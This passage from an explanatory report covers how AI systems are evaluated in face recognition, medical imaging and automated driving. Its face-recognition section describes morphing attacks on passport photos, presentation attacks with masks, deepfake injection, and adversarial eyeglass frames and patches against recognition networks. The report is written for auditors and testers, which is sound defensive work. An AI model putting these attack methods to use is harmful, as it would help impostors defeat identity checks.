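At a match threshold of 0.80, searches for black women who were not in the gallery produced false positives about 250 times as often as searches for white people who were not in it. The person at risk is usually the one wrongly matched, most often someone of the same sex and ethnicity, whom the police may then treat as a suspect. At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the system found only 87% of the black people who were in the gallery, compared with 91% of white people and 98% of Asian people.

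The zeros at 0.90 do not show that the setting is safe in the live database. Even if the searches had been independent, the true rate could be almost 0.08%, and a gallery about 100 times larger could raise that to 8%. But each volunteer supplied about ten pictures, so the searches were not independent. The laboratory reports a standard error of 0.5 percentage points for the overall rate at 0.80, twice what 3,914 independent searches would produce, so the searches provide only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

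Wilding and Boffey report that police forces successfully lobbied to use the more biased system, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). A laboratory can measure the trade-off, but the police forces chose the setting without giving the people in the gallery a say.

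The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. That result guarantees little unless the Home Office states how large a difference the test could have detected. At a threshold of 0.85, the National Physical Laboratory judged the differences in false positive rates not statistically significant, although the rate was 1.2% for black women and zero for white people.

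### Pictures from outside the laboratory

The volunteers' pictures were mostly sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, but surveillance cameras often capture far fewer. Grother shows a 32-by-24-pixel face image that scores high against a picture of a stranger, and reports that turning the head increases both false matches and false non-matches. A threshold that limits false matches to one in a million on portraits may therefore allow far more on poor pictures.

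By March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States that involved a mistaken face match. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after police ran a face recognition search on a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. Nobody has a large collection of such pictures with reliable names attached, so no laboratory can measure how often searches like this go wrong. Human review is a limited safeguard because algorithms tend to fail on pictures that people also find difficult. In Gatlin's case, the police had also steered a witness towards identifying him.

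Errors also increase with the time since enrolment. One 2024 algorithm, tested on travellers enrolled as young teenagers, failed to recognise 15.5% of the girls and 22.3% of the boys ten years later, though Grother notes that other algorithms did much better. A border authority that issues ten-year passports should ask for an algorithm's ten-year miss rate.

### Masks, morphs and deepfakes

None of these error rates covers people who try to deceive the system. In a presentation attack, an impostor shows the camera a photograph, a screen or a mask of someone else. Face pictures are easier to obtain than fingerprints, because people post them online. ISO/IEC 30107-3 specifies how to test defences against such attacks, using three main measures:

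- the *attack presentation classification error rate*, the share of attacks with one type of artefact that the detector takes for a real face;
- the *bona fide presentation classification error rate*, the share of real faces that it takes for attacks;
- the *impostor attack presentation accept rate*, the share of attacks that get through the whole system, including the face comparison.

If a detector lets through 10% of attacks with a mask, and the recogniser matches 60% of those to the victim, the whole system accepts 6%. Testers have to report the detector's error rate separately for each type of artefact, because a detector that always catches nine types and never catches the tenth has an average error of 10%, but an attacker would use the tenth. If 150 independent attempts with one mask all fail, the success rate of that mask is below 2% with 95% confidence, but a better mask may succeed.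 The standard sets no pass mark, so the buyer or a certification scheme has to choose one.

A morph is a single picture blended from two people's faces. In some countries applicants supply their own passport photograph, so an accomplice can submit a morph and receive a genuine passport. An impostor can also use this passport at the border gate, because the stored picture resembles both people. A test on unaltered portraits cannot reveal this weakness, however low the false match rate.

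The passport office can run a detector on the submitted picture alone, but Grother reports that such detectors work only on the morphing methods they were trained on. At the border, a detector can also compare the stored picture with the live one, which generalises better to new methods. Morphs are probably rare, so false alarms are a problem. If one application in 10,000 contained a morph and a detector wrongly flagged 1% of genuine pictures, officials would have to examine about 100 honest applicants for every morph.

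An attacker may also bypass the camera and feed a deepfake, a synthetic picture or video, directly into the software. ISO/IEC 30107-3 does not cover this, because it deals with attacks at the sensor. DIN's *Information technology* lists a project for a standard, ISO/IEC 26655, on testing and reporting the detection of biometric deepfake attacks. Work began on 11 May 2026, so auditors cannot use the standard yet.

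These evaluations also miss attacks on the network itself, such as backdoors. The Federal Office for Information Security's undated overview, *Biometrie als KI-Anwendungsfeld*, mentions printed eyeglass frames and cap patches as possible adversarial examples. It reports that standards that can guarantee a specific level of security against such attacks are missing or unfinished.

### Certificates for devices

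Some schemes go further than NIST and test biometric components for certification. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association for passwordless login, certifies them based on laboratory tests of recognition errors and presentation attacks. Germany's guideline TR-03166 has a similar purpose. The Federal Office for Information Security's evaluation guidance (2024) describes how to assess face and fingerprint systems, mainly in smartphones.

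Such a certificate is useful to a bank that lets customers log in with their phones, but it does not apply to a border gate or a police search. A phone compares a face with its owner's template and can demand a PIN after a few failures. A police system may compare one face with 19 million others, and an impostor at a border gate can choose in advance which passport to carry.

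## Clinical studies of medical networks

A mammogram network helps a woman only if it marks her tumour, the radiologist then calls her back, and earlier treatment benefits her. A test on stored images covers only the first step, but clinical researchers have study designs that cover more.

| Design | What the researchers do | What the result is about |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Run the network on stored images with known diagnoses | The network |
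| External validation | Repeat the test with images from hospitals that supplied no training data | The network, at those hospitals |
| Reader study | Have clinicians read the same stored cases with and without the network | The clinician with the network, in artificial conditions |
| Prospective study in practice | Use the network on new patients as they arrive | The network or the clinician with it, in real conditions |
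| Randomised trial | Assign patients by chance to care with or without the network | The clinician with the network, and the patient's outcome if the follow-up is long enough |

With random assignment, the two groups of patients differ only by chance and in whether the network was used. Without it, a hospital that finds more cancers after buying a network may have found them because it screened older women that year.

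### Prevalence and predictive value

Researchers usually report a network's sensitivity, the share of diseased cases it flags, and its specificity, the share of healthy cases it clears. A woman with a flagged mammogram needs a different number, the probability that she has cancer. This positive predictive value also depends on the prevalence, the share of the people tested who have the disease:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

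Suppose a network with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% checks 10,000 people, of whom 1% are ill. It flags 90 of the 100 ill people and 990 of the 9,900 healthy ones, so only 90 of the 1,080 flagged people are ill, a positive predictive value of about 8%. In a test set where half the images show disease, the same network would have a positive predictive value of 90%.

Low prevalence also means that studies must be large. If 0.6% of screened women have cancer, researchers have to screen about 33,000 women to include 200 cancers. Even then, a measured sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points.

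Many researchers therefore build test sets from cancers that hospitals already know about, but the result depends on how the hospitals found them. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a mammogram product on stored images. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, which are found between screenings after a negative result. A test set without interval cancers would make the product look much more sensitive than it is.

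Researchers can also choose the wrong label. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an American program that selected patients for extra care using their medical costs as a measure of illness. Because less money is spent on black patients than on other patients who are equally ill, the program overlooked many of them, even though it predicted costs accurately. In a simulation that used a direct measure of illness instead, the share of black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

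### Pneumonia networks at other hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* that nobody had tested whether networks that read X-rays worked at hospitals other than the ones that supplied their training data. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They trained the same type of network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both.

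The table shows each network's AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without pneumonia. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Training images | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

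When Zech and colleagues pooled the test images from NIH and Mount Sinai, the network trained on both reached an AUC of 0.931, far higher than on either hospital's images alone. This is because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH, so a network can do well on the pooled images by giving every Mount Sinai image a higher score. Ranking the images by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. The researchers also trained a network to recognise the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of images from both places.

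To check this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the two training hospitals. When one hospital's rate was about ten times the other's, performance on new images from those two hospitals improved, but performance in Indiana did not. As with the COVID-19 networks that learned to recognise the source of an X-ray, testing only on images from the training hospitals would have hidden the problem.

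The Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. The true AUC of the jointly trained network could plausibly lie between 0.745 and 0.885. People also labelled the Indiana images by hand, while software extracted the labels at the other two sites from radiologists' reports, so some of the differences may come from the labels.

Results still vary widely from place to place. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research from 2015 to 2025, calculates an average AUC of about 0.89 for mammogram networks working alone. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, runs from 0.73 to 0.96. Neither study year nor design explains the spread, so the review recommends that each screening programme validate a network on its own images.

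### Clinicians who follow the network

Clinicians can miss a network's mistakes through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. For this reason, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, questions the common assumption that a clinician and a network will catch each other's mistakes.

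Sánchez reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The experimenters wrote the suggestions, with a far higher error rate than real products have, so these figures do not estimate the harm in practice.

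Missing alerts can also mislead readers. Ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without a network's marks. For cancers the network had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when they used it. If a network with a sensitivity of 90% checked 100 women with cancer, it would miss about ten of the cancers. At the study's rates, readers would find about seven of those ten unaided and about four with the network. Its marks would have to help them find at least three more of the other 90 cancers to make up for the loss, and testing the network alone can't show whether they do.

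A network can improve people's average accuracy even when they trust it too much. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people who read X-rays became 13.4 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 4.8 points less accurate when it was wrong. On these figures, the AI would improve average accuracy if it was right more than 26% of the time. For students, who lost 9.6 points when it was wrong, it would have to be right more than 42% of the time. But average accuracy gives a missed cancer the same weight as a false alarm.

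*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a small study of bulges in the brain's arteries, found that the AI's false alarms misled inexperienced readers more than very experienced ones. Inexperienced readers rated 23% of the scans with false alarms as unremarkable when they used the AI, and 63% when they did not. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way.

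Studies that measure only the diagnosis may miss the harm a misleading AI estimate does to treatment decisions. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors assessed breast images alongside deliberately misleading AI estimates. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the right diagnostic category, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the wrong estimate.

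Training may not stop wrong AI advice from misleading physicians. According to Sánchez, physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI reasoned less accurately when a language model's suggestions contained planted errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the harm. In another experiment, wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert.

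Clinicians can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a randomised trial, 50 physicians worked through written cases, and half of the physicians had access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The median score was 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Newer models are more capable, but physicians who cannot tell when to believe a model will not benefit from the improvement.

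### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer of the eye, and cause blindness if doctors don't catch the damage early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retina specialists when Google tested a network there, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and waited up to ten weeks for a specialist's answer. The network could produce a result in less than ten minutes, and it was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory.

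For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics. The nurses often worked in poor light and photographed dozens of patients an hour, and the network rejected more than a fifth of the images as unreadable. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist on another day, even if the nurse could find nothing wrong. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one nurse said the clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

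A test on readable images alone does not measure how many cases are missed because the network rejects images. If a network rejects 20% of images and detects 90% of the disease cases in the rest, it finds only 72% of all cases, assuming that disease is equally common in both groups. Patients whose images are rejected may go undiagnosed if they cannot make an extra trip to be examined. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that the researchers changed the procedure so that specialists first reviewed the rejected images together with the patients' records.

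*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a prospective study of a network at nine clinics, with 7,651 patients. The network detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while the regional specialists who checked its work detected 84.8%. Specificity was about 95% for both. More highly trained specialists determined the correct diagnoses.

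These figures measure the network's performance in real clinics, but they exclude patients whose eyes the nurses could not photograph. Because specialists checked every image, the study does not show what would happen if patients relied on the network alone. It also had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether using the network reduced blindness.

English researchers have evaluated a safeguard on 20,258 eye screenings, according to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*. Software replaces the first human grader, and people check every case it flags and a random 10% of those it clears. The random sample lets the programme estimate how many cases the software misses without having people check every case it clears.

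### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence for any medical network comes from the Swedish randomised trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest.

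Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and had 44% less reading to do. Some of the additional cancers may grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, a problem called overdiagnosis, so a higher detection rate does not necessarily mean that screening misses fewer dangerous cancers. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, and the researchers followed the women for two years to measure it.

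*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to call AI screening non-inferior if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher than the standard one. The upper end of the interval is just below 1.20, so AI screening met this criterion.

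The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", based on 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time.

Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. In this trial, sensitivity means the cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers and the interval cancers together. The published rates imply about 338 cancers found at screening with AI and 262 without:

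with AI: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

without AI: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Most of the improvement comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, since there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Doctors might have found many of the other 65 or so at the next screening, or those cancers might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by a European expert panel, considers a benefit more likely than overdiagnosis because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This makes a benefit plausible, but a small invasive cancer can be harmless. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

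MASAI also tested only one product, in one country's screening programme. A much larger British trial, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), had begun recruiting by early December 2026, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The trial costs £10 million, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

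The researchers plan to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres, according to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025). Each clinic day will follow one of three procedures, chosen at random: standard reading by two people, AI in place of the second reader, or AI that decides whether one or two people read the images. The researchers will look for at least one additional cancer per 1,000 women and accept at most two additional recalls. Different centres will use different products, and the researchers will compare results by age, ethnicity and breast density.

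In EDITH, if the AI can't process a woman's mammogram, two people will read it, but she will stay in her original group for the analysis. The result will therefore cover the whole procedure, including the cases the AI can't process. The interval cancer results will take longer, probably until at least the end of 2031, because the researchers need about three years of follow-up after the last women join.

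### Bowel examinations and loss of skill

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Networks can mark suspicious spots on the live video. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a combined analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients with a network's help and in 36.7% without it.

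The benefit may be smaller in everyday use. When Zhou's hospital at Stanford tried a network for three months, doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with it and 41.8% without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and the unit stopped using the network. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that networks also lead doctors to remove 11% to 39% more harmless polyps, and that no randomised trial has yet shown fewer bowel cancers or deaths. Because such evidence was lacking, the American Gastroenterological Association recommended neither for nor against the networks in its 2025 guideline.

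Doctors who get used to a network may also become worse at working without it. In four Polish centres, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of unassisted examinations in the three months before the centres introduced a network, and in 22.4% in the three months after. Researchers did not assign patients to the two periods at random or report how long the doctors looked, which affects how much they find. However, the later group contained a higher proportion of men, who have more adenomas, and this should have raised the rate.

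Zhou adds that the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* mentions a later prospective trial, which found that doctors' unassisted skills neither improved nor declined. Loss of skill is therefore possible but unconfirmed. A hospital can check for it by measuring its doctors' results on days without the network, which it needs anyway in case the network breaks down.

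### Evidence before or after release

Regulators can authorise a medical network without a trial of its effect on patients. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen et al., 2025) surveyed 173 AI products with a European CE mark and found peer-reviewed evidence for 66% of them, up from 36% of 100 products in an earlier survey. Most of the studies measured diagnostic accuracy. Only 31% of the products had evidence of an effect on clinicians' decisions, treatment, patients or costs.

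One argument for stricter requirements before release is that hospitals have overlooked failures. Sánchez describes a commercial program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors see one alert at a time, so they could hardly have worked out these rates themselves. Beede also wants developers to study networks in clinics before widespread use, since many of the problems in Thailand were unrelated to accuracy on stored images.

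The main argument for gathering evidence after release is that trials are slow. MASAI took almost five years from its first participant to its final results. It tested version 1.7 of its software, and researchers have since compared that version with version 2.1, which scores the same mammograms differently. If every new version needed a trial like MASAI, patients would always get outdated software. Many Swedish regions began using AI in breast screening without waiting for a second trial, while *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calls for one in another health system.

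Studies of networks already in use can be large and quick, but they are harder to interpret. The European panel cites two non-randomised studies in which breast cancer detection was 17% and 18% higher with AI. MASAI also found higher detection with AI, but in the non-randomised studies, differences between the groups of women could account for part of the increase.

A health service can avoid some of this uncertainty by introducing a network at its hospitals in random order. Four American stroke centres did this with software that detects blocked brain arteries on scans and alerts the treatment team. All four eventually received the software, and those still waiting for it served as the comparison group. Among 243 patients, doctors began removing the clot about 11 minutes sooner with the software, according to Sánchez. The study was too small to show whether patients recovered better.

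## Simulation, scenario tests and road records of automated vehicles

Whether a car hits a pedestrian depends on its pedestrian detector, its other sensors, its prediction and planning software, and its brakes. A useful guarantee therefore covers the whole vehicle in its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and times of day in which it may drive itself. The domain matters because a car that is safe on dry city streets can be dangerous on a motorway with roadworks.

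### From a missed pedestrian to a collision

Suppose a car is travelling at v = 13.9 metres per second (50 km/h) when a woman steps onto the road 40 metres ahead. The detector has to find her in the sensor data. A tracker links detections from successive pictures into one moving object, and a planner predicts where she will go and chooses a response. Finally, the brakes have to slow the car. If t seconds pass between the first detection and the start of braking, and the brakes slow the car by a metres per second every second, the car stops after

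d = v × t + v² / (2a)

With t = 0.5 and a = 7, this is about 21 metres. The car therefore has 19 metres to spare, which it covers in 1.4 seconds. At 30 pictures a second, a camera takes about 41 in that time. The detector could miss the woman in all 41, and the car would still stop in time if the detector found her in the next one. If the detector first found her at 15 metres, the car would hit her at about 32 km/h.

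A miss rate of 5% per picture can thus be harmless or deadly, depending on whether the misses are independent. If they are, 41 in a row will practically never happen. But if the detector misses one pedestrian in 20 for as long as she is in view, perhaps because of a dark coat, the car may hit one in 20 people who step out like this, unless another sensor detects them.

An automated vehicle can also hit a pedestrian it has detected. When an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle in 2018, its software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board. The software kept changing its classification of her and discarded the record of her earlier movement each time, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, mention another crash, in which a car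 run by the robotaxi company Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports a collision after a robotaxi from Alphabet's Waymo had followed a police officer's directions and its view of the officer was then briefly blocked. Testing whether the network recognises police officers in single pictures would not cover this problem.

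### 275 million miles without a death

The most direct evidence about a whole vehicle is its crash record, but deaths are rare. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to match human drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. If r is the probability of a death per mile, the rule of three gives the number n of miles without a death that they would need for 95% confidence:

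n ≈ 3.0 / r = 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to complete the required 275 million miles without a death. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Even cars with half the death rate of human drivers would have only a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. If their death rate equaled that of human drivers, testers would need about 8.8 billion miles to measure it to within 20%. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release.

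The calculation also assumes that r stays the same, which a software change can invalidate. Miles driven by the old version count as evidence about the new one only if the developer can show that the new version is at least as safe. This problem remains even for a fleet as large as Waymo's. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts Waymo's driverless mileage at 170.7 million by the end of 2025, and the company had reached 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. At that pace of nearly 4 million miles a week, the fleet would need about 16 months to drive 275 million miles on one unchanged version.

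### Scenarios and simulation

Developers can get evidence sooner by testing the situations that matter most. They compile a catalogue of scenarios, such as a child running out from behind a van, and vary the speeds, distances and light. If they know how often each scenario occurs per mile and how often the car crashes in it, they can estimate the overall crash rate:

crash rate = sum over all scenarios of (frequency × probability of a crash)

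This also assumes that the catalogue is complete and its frequencies are right. If the catalogue omits a scenario that occurs once every 100,000 miles, and the car crashes in one of ten such cases, that scenario alone adds one crash per million miles, which is more than Waymo's reported rate of injury crashes.

Simulation lets developers run millions of scenarios without endangering anyone, but the results apply to real roads only if the simulated sensors, road surface and people behave enough like real ones. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) compared a simulator with a real car on a test track, in scenarios where a pedestrian crossed the road. They found that 62.5% of the test cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track. The simulator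 was useful for choosing which cases to try with a real car, but about one in 15 of the cases it classed as safe was unsafe on the track.

Developers can also recreate real crashes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the software avoids many mistakes that kill people. But the test can't reveal any mistakes the software makes that people hardly ever do, because those are missing from a collection of human crashes.

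Importance sampling reduces the number of simulations needed. The developer makes dangerous situations more common in the simulator than on the road, then gives each resulting crash less weight:

estimated crash probability = (1/n) × sum over the simulated crashes of p(x)/q(x)

Here p(x) is how likely situation x is on the road and q(x) is how likely it is in the simulator. Suppose a pedestrian steps out at the last moment in one encounter in 100,000 on the road, and the simulator raises this to one in two. Each crash in such an encounter has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. If 1,000 simulated encounters produce 50 of these crashes and no others, the estimated rate on the road is one crash per million encounters. Ordinary sampling would need a million encounters, on average, to produce one crash.

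The method also assumes that the developer knows p. If pedestrians step out like this three times as often as assumed, the true crash probability from these encounters is three times the estimate. The simulator also has to produce every kind of dangerous situation often enough, and the developer may not have thought of them all.

### Mild crashes as an indicator

Mild crashes happen far more often than deadly ones, so fewer miles are enough to measure their rate. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports that 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rate of low-severity events. The analysis includes simulated collisions, which show what might have happened if the operator had not taken over. The Waymo car ran into the back of another vehicle in only one event, which was simulated. Such crashes were also rare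 in later driverless records. In about 50 million miles, Teoh and colleagues counted two police-reportable two-vehicle crashes in which a Waymo car rear-ended another vehicle, a rate 91% below that of human drivers.

An auditor who estimates the rate of deaths from the rate of mild crashes has to assume a fixed ratio between the two. Waymo's figures cast doubt on this assumption, because its human benchmark has about 18 injury crashes for each crash with a serious injury or death, while Waymo's own record has about 61. Applying the human ratio to Waymo would underestimate its improvement in serious crashes, but a car with a different weakness could have few minor crashes and a high share of deadly ones.

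Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that driverless cars also differ from human drivers in the kinds of crashes they have. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was only 23% to 46% of the share among human drivers, depending on the definitions used. For single-vehicle crashes, the range was 19% to 56%. Jang used a language model to classify the crash reports, and it chose the right type in only about 74% of the cases he could check. When he corrected for its errors, however, the result for single-vehicle crashes became stronger.

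### Waymo's road record

Waymo has published the largest road record of any driverless fleet, covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares the number of crashes involving Waymo's cars with the number expected if average human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas. The 95% intervals are calculated from the crash counts and do not include uncertainty in the human benchmark.

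| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,023 | 182 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |

The figures include every crash, regardless of fault. Almost half of the difference in injury crashes comes from intersections, where Waymo counted 15 crashes with other vehicles instead of the expected 404. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 instead of the expected 169.

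Waymo built the benchmark from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. Because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, Waymo divided the number of reported injury crashes by 0.68. It also gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be denser and have more crashes. The mileage data did not allow Waymo to adjust for time of day.

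Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide with each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100. A robotaxi that travels 100 miles and collides with somebody else's car has the same record as each of those drivers, but comparing it with the human rate of one crash per 200 miles would make it seem twice as dangerous.

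Waymo's page has no separate figure for deaths because the company considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant result. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the first 50 million miles, but human drivers would have been involved in only about 1.1 over that distance. At that rate, there would have been a 33% chance of no fatal crashes.

### How large is the reduction?

Independent researchers agree that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but not on how much less. Companies must report tiny scrapes that human drivers don't. To account for this, Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, read the reports on 736 crashes of automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. They found 159 that a reasonable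 person would or might have reported, of which 64 involved driverless Waymo cars.

Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, which is 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 3% higher, though Waymo had only two crashes there.

The two analyses differ partly because they use different benchmarks for San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes there at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes would raise the lower figure only to about 1.9. Much of the remaining gap may be due to geography, since Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area and did not give extra weight to the dense streets where Waymo drives. Their benchmark may therefore be too low for a fair comparison,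 but Waymo's depends heavily on its weighting.

San Francisco matters because it accounts for more than half of the injury crashes expected in Waymo's table. If the human rate there were 1.9 per million miles instead of 6.71, the overall reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 71%. The benefit would still be large, but Waymo's September 2026 statement that at least 841 people avoided injury would be a considerable overestimate.

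Another dispute is over how much of the reduction in injuries comes from cars being empty. Robotaxis often drive without passengers, so a crash may injure nobody even if it would have hurt a human driver. Teoh and colleagues examined 64 Waymo crashes and found that the car was empty in 31 of them. Jang compared crashes above a minimum severity and found that 28% of those with driverless cars involved an injury, compared with 66% of those with human drivers. Among driverless cars with people in them, the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its figures include people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Airbag crashes fell about as much as injury crashes, so empty cars can't explain most of the benefit.

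The average human driver is also a low standard, because the benchmark includes people who are drunk, distracted or driving old cars. Researchers from the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that over 25.3 million miles Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers of newer cars. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) used Uber drivers in San Francisco as a comparison, but its data included only about a million driverless Waymo miles. Nobody has published a comparison of crashes per mile between automated vehicles and sober, attentive drivers.

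All these studies use information from the operators. Waymo supplies the mileage, and companies write the crash reports themselves. The coded data indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but Jang's language model classified only seven of these the same way from the written descriptions. The descriptions also left out some injuries and airbag deployments recorded elsewhere in the same reports. An auditor should therefore check a sample of the reports against police records or video.

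### Faults that the averages did not reveal

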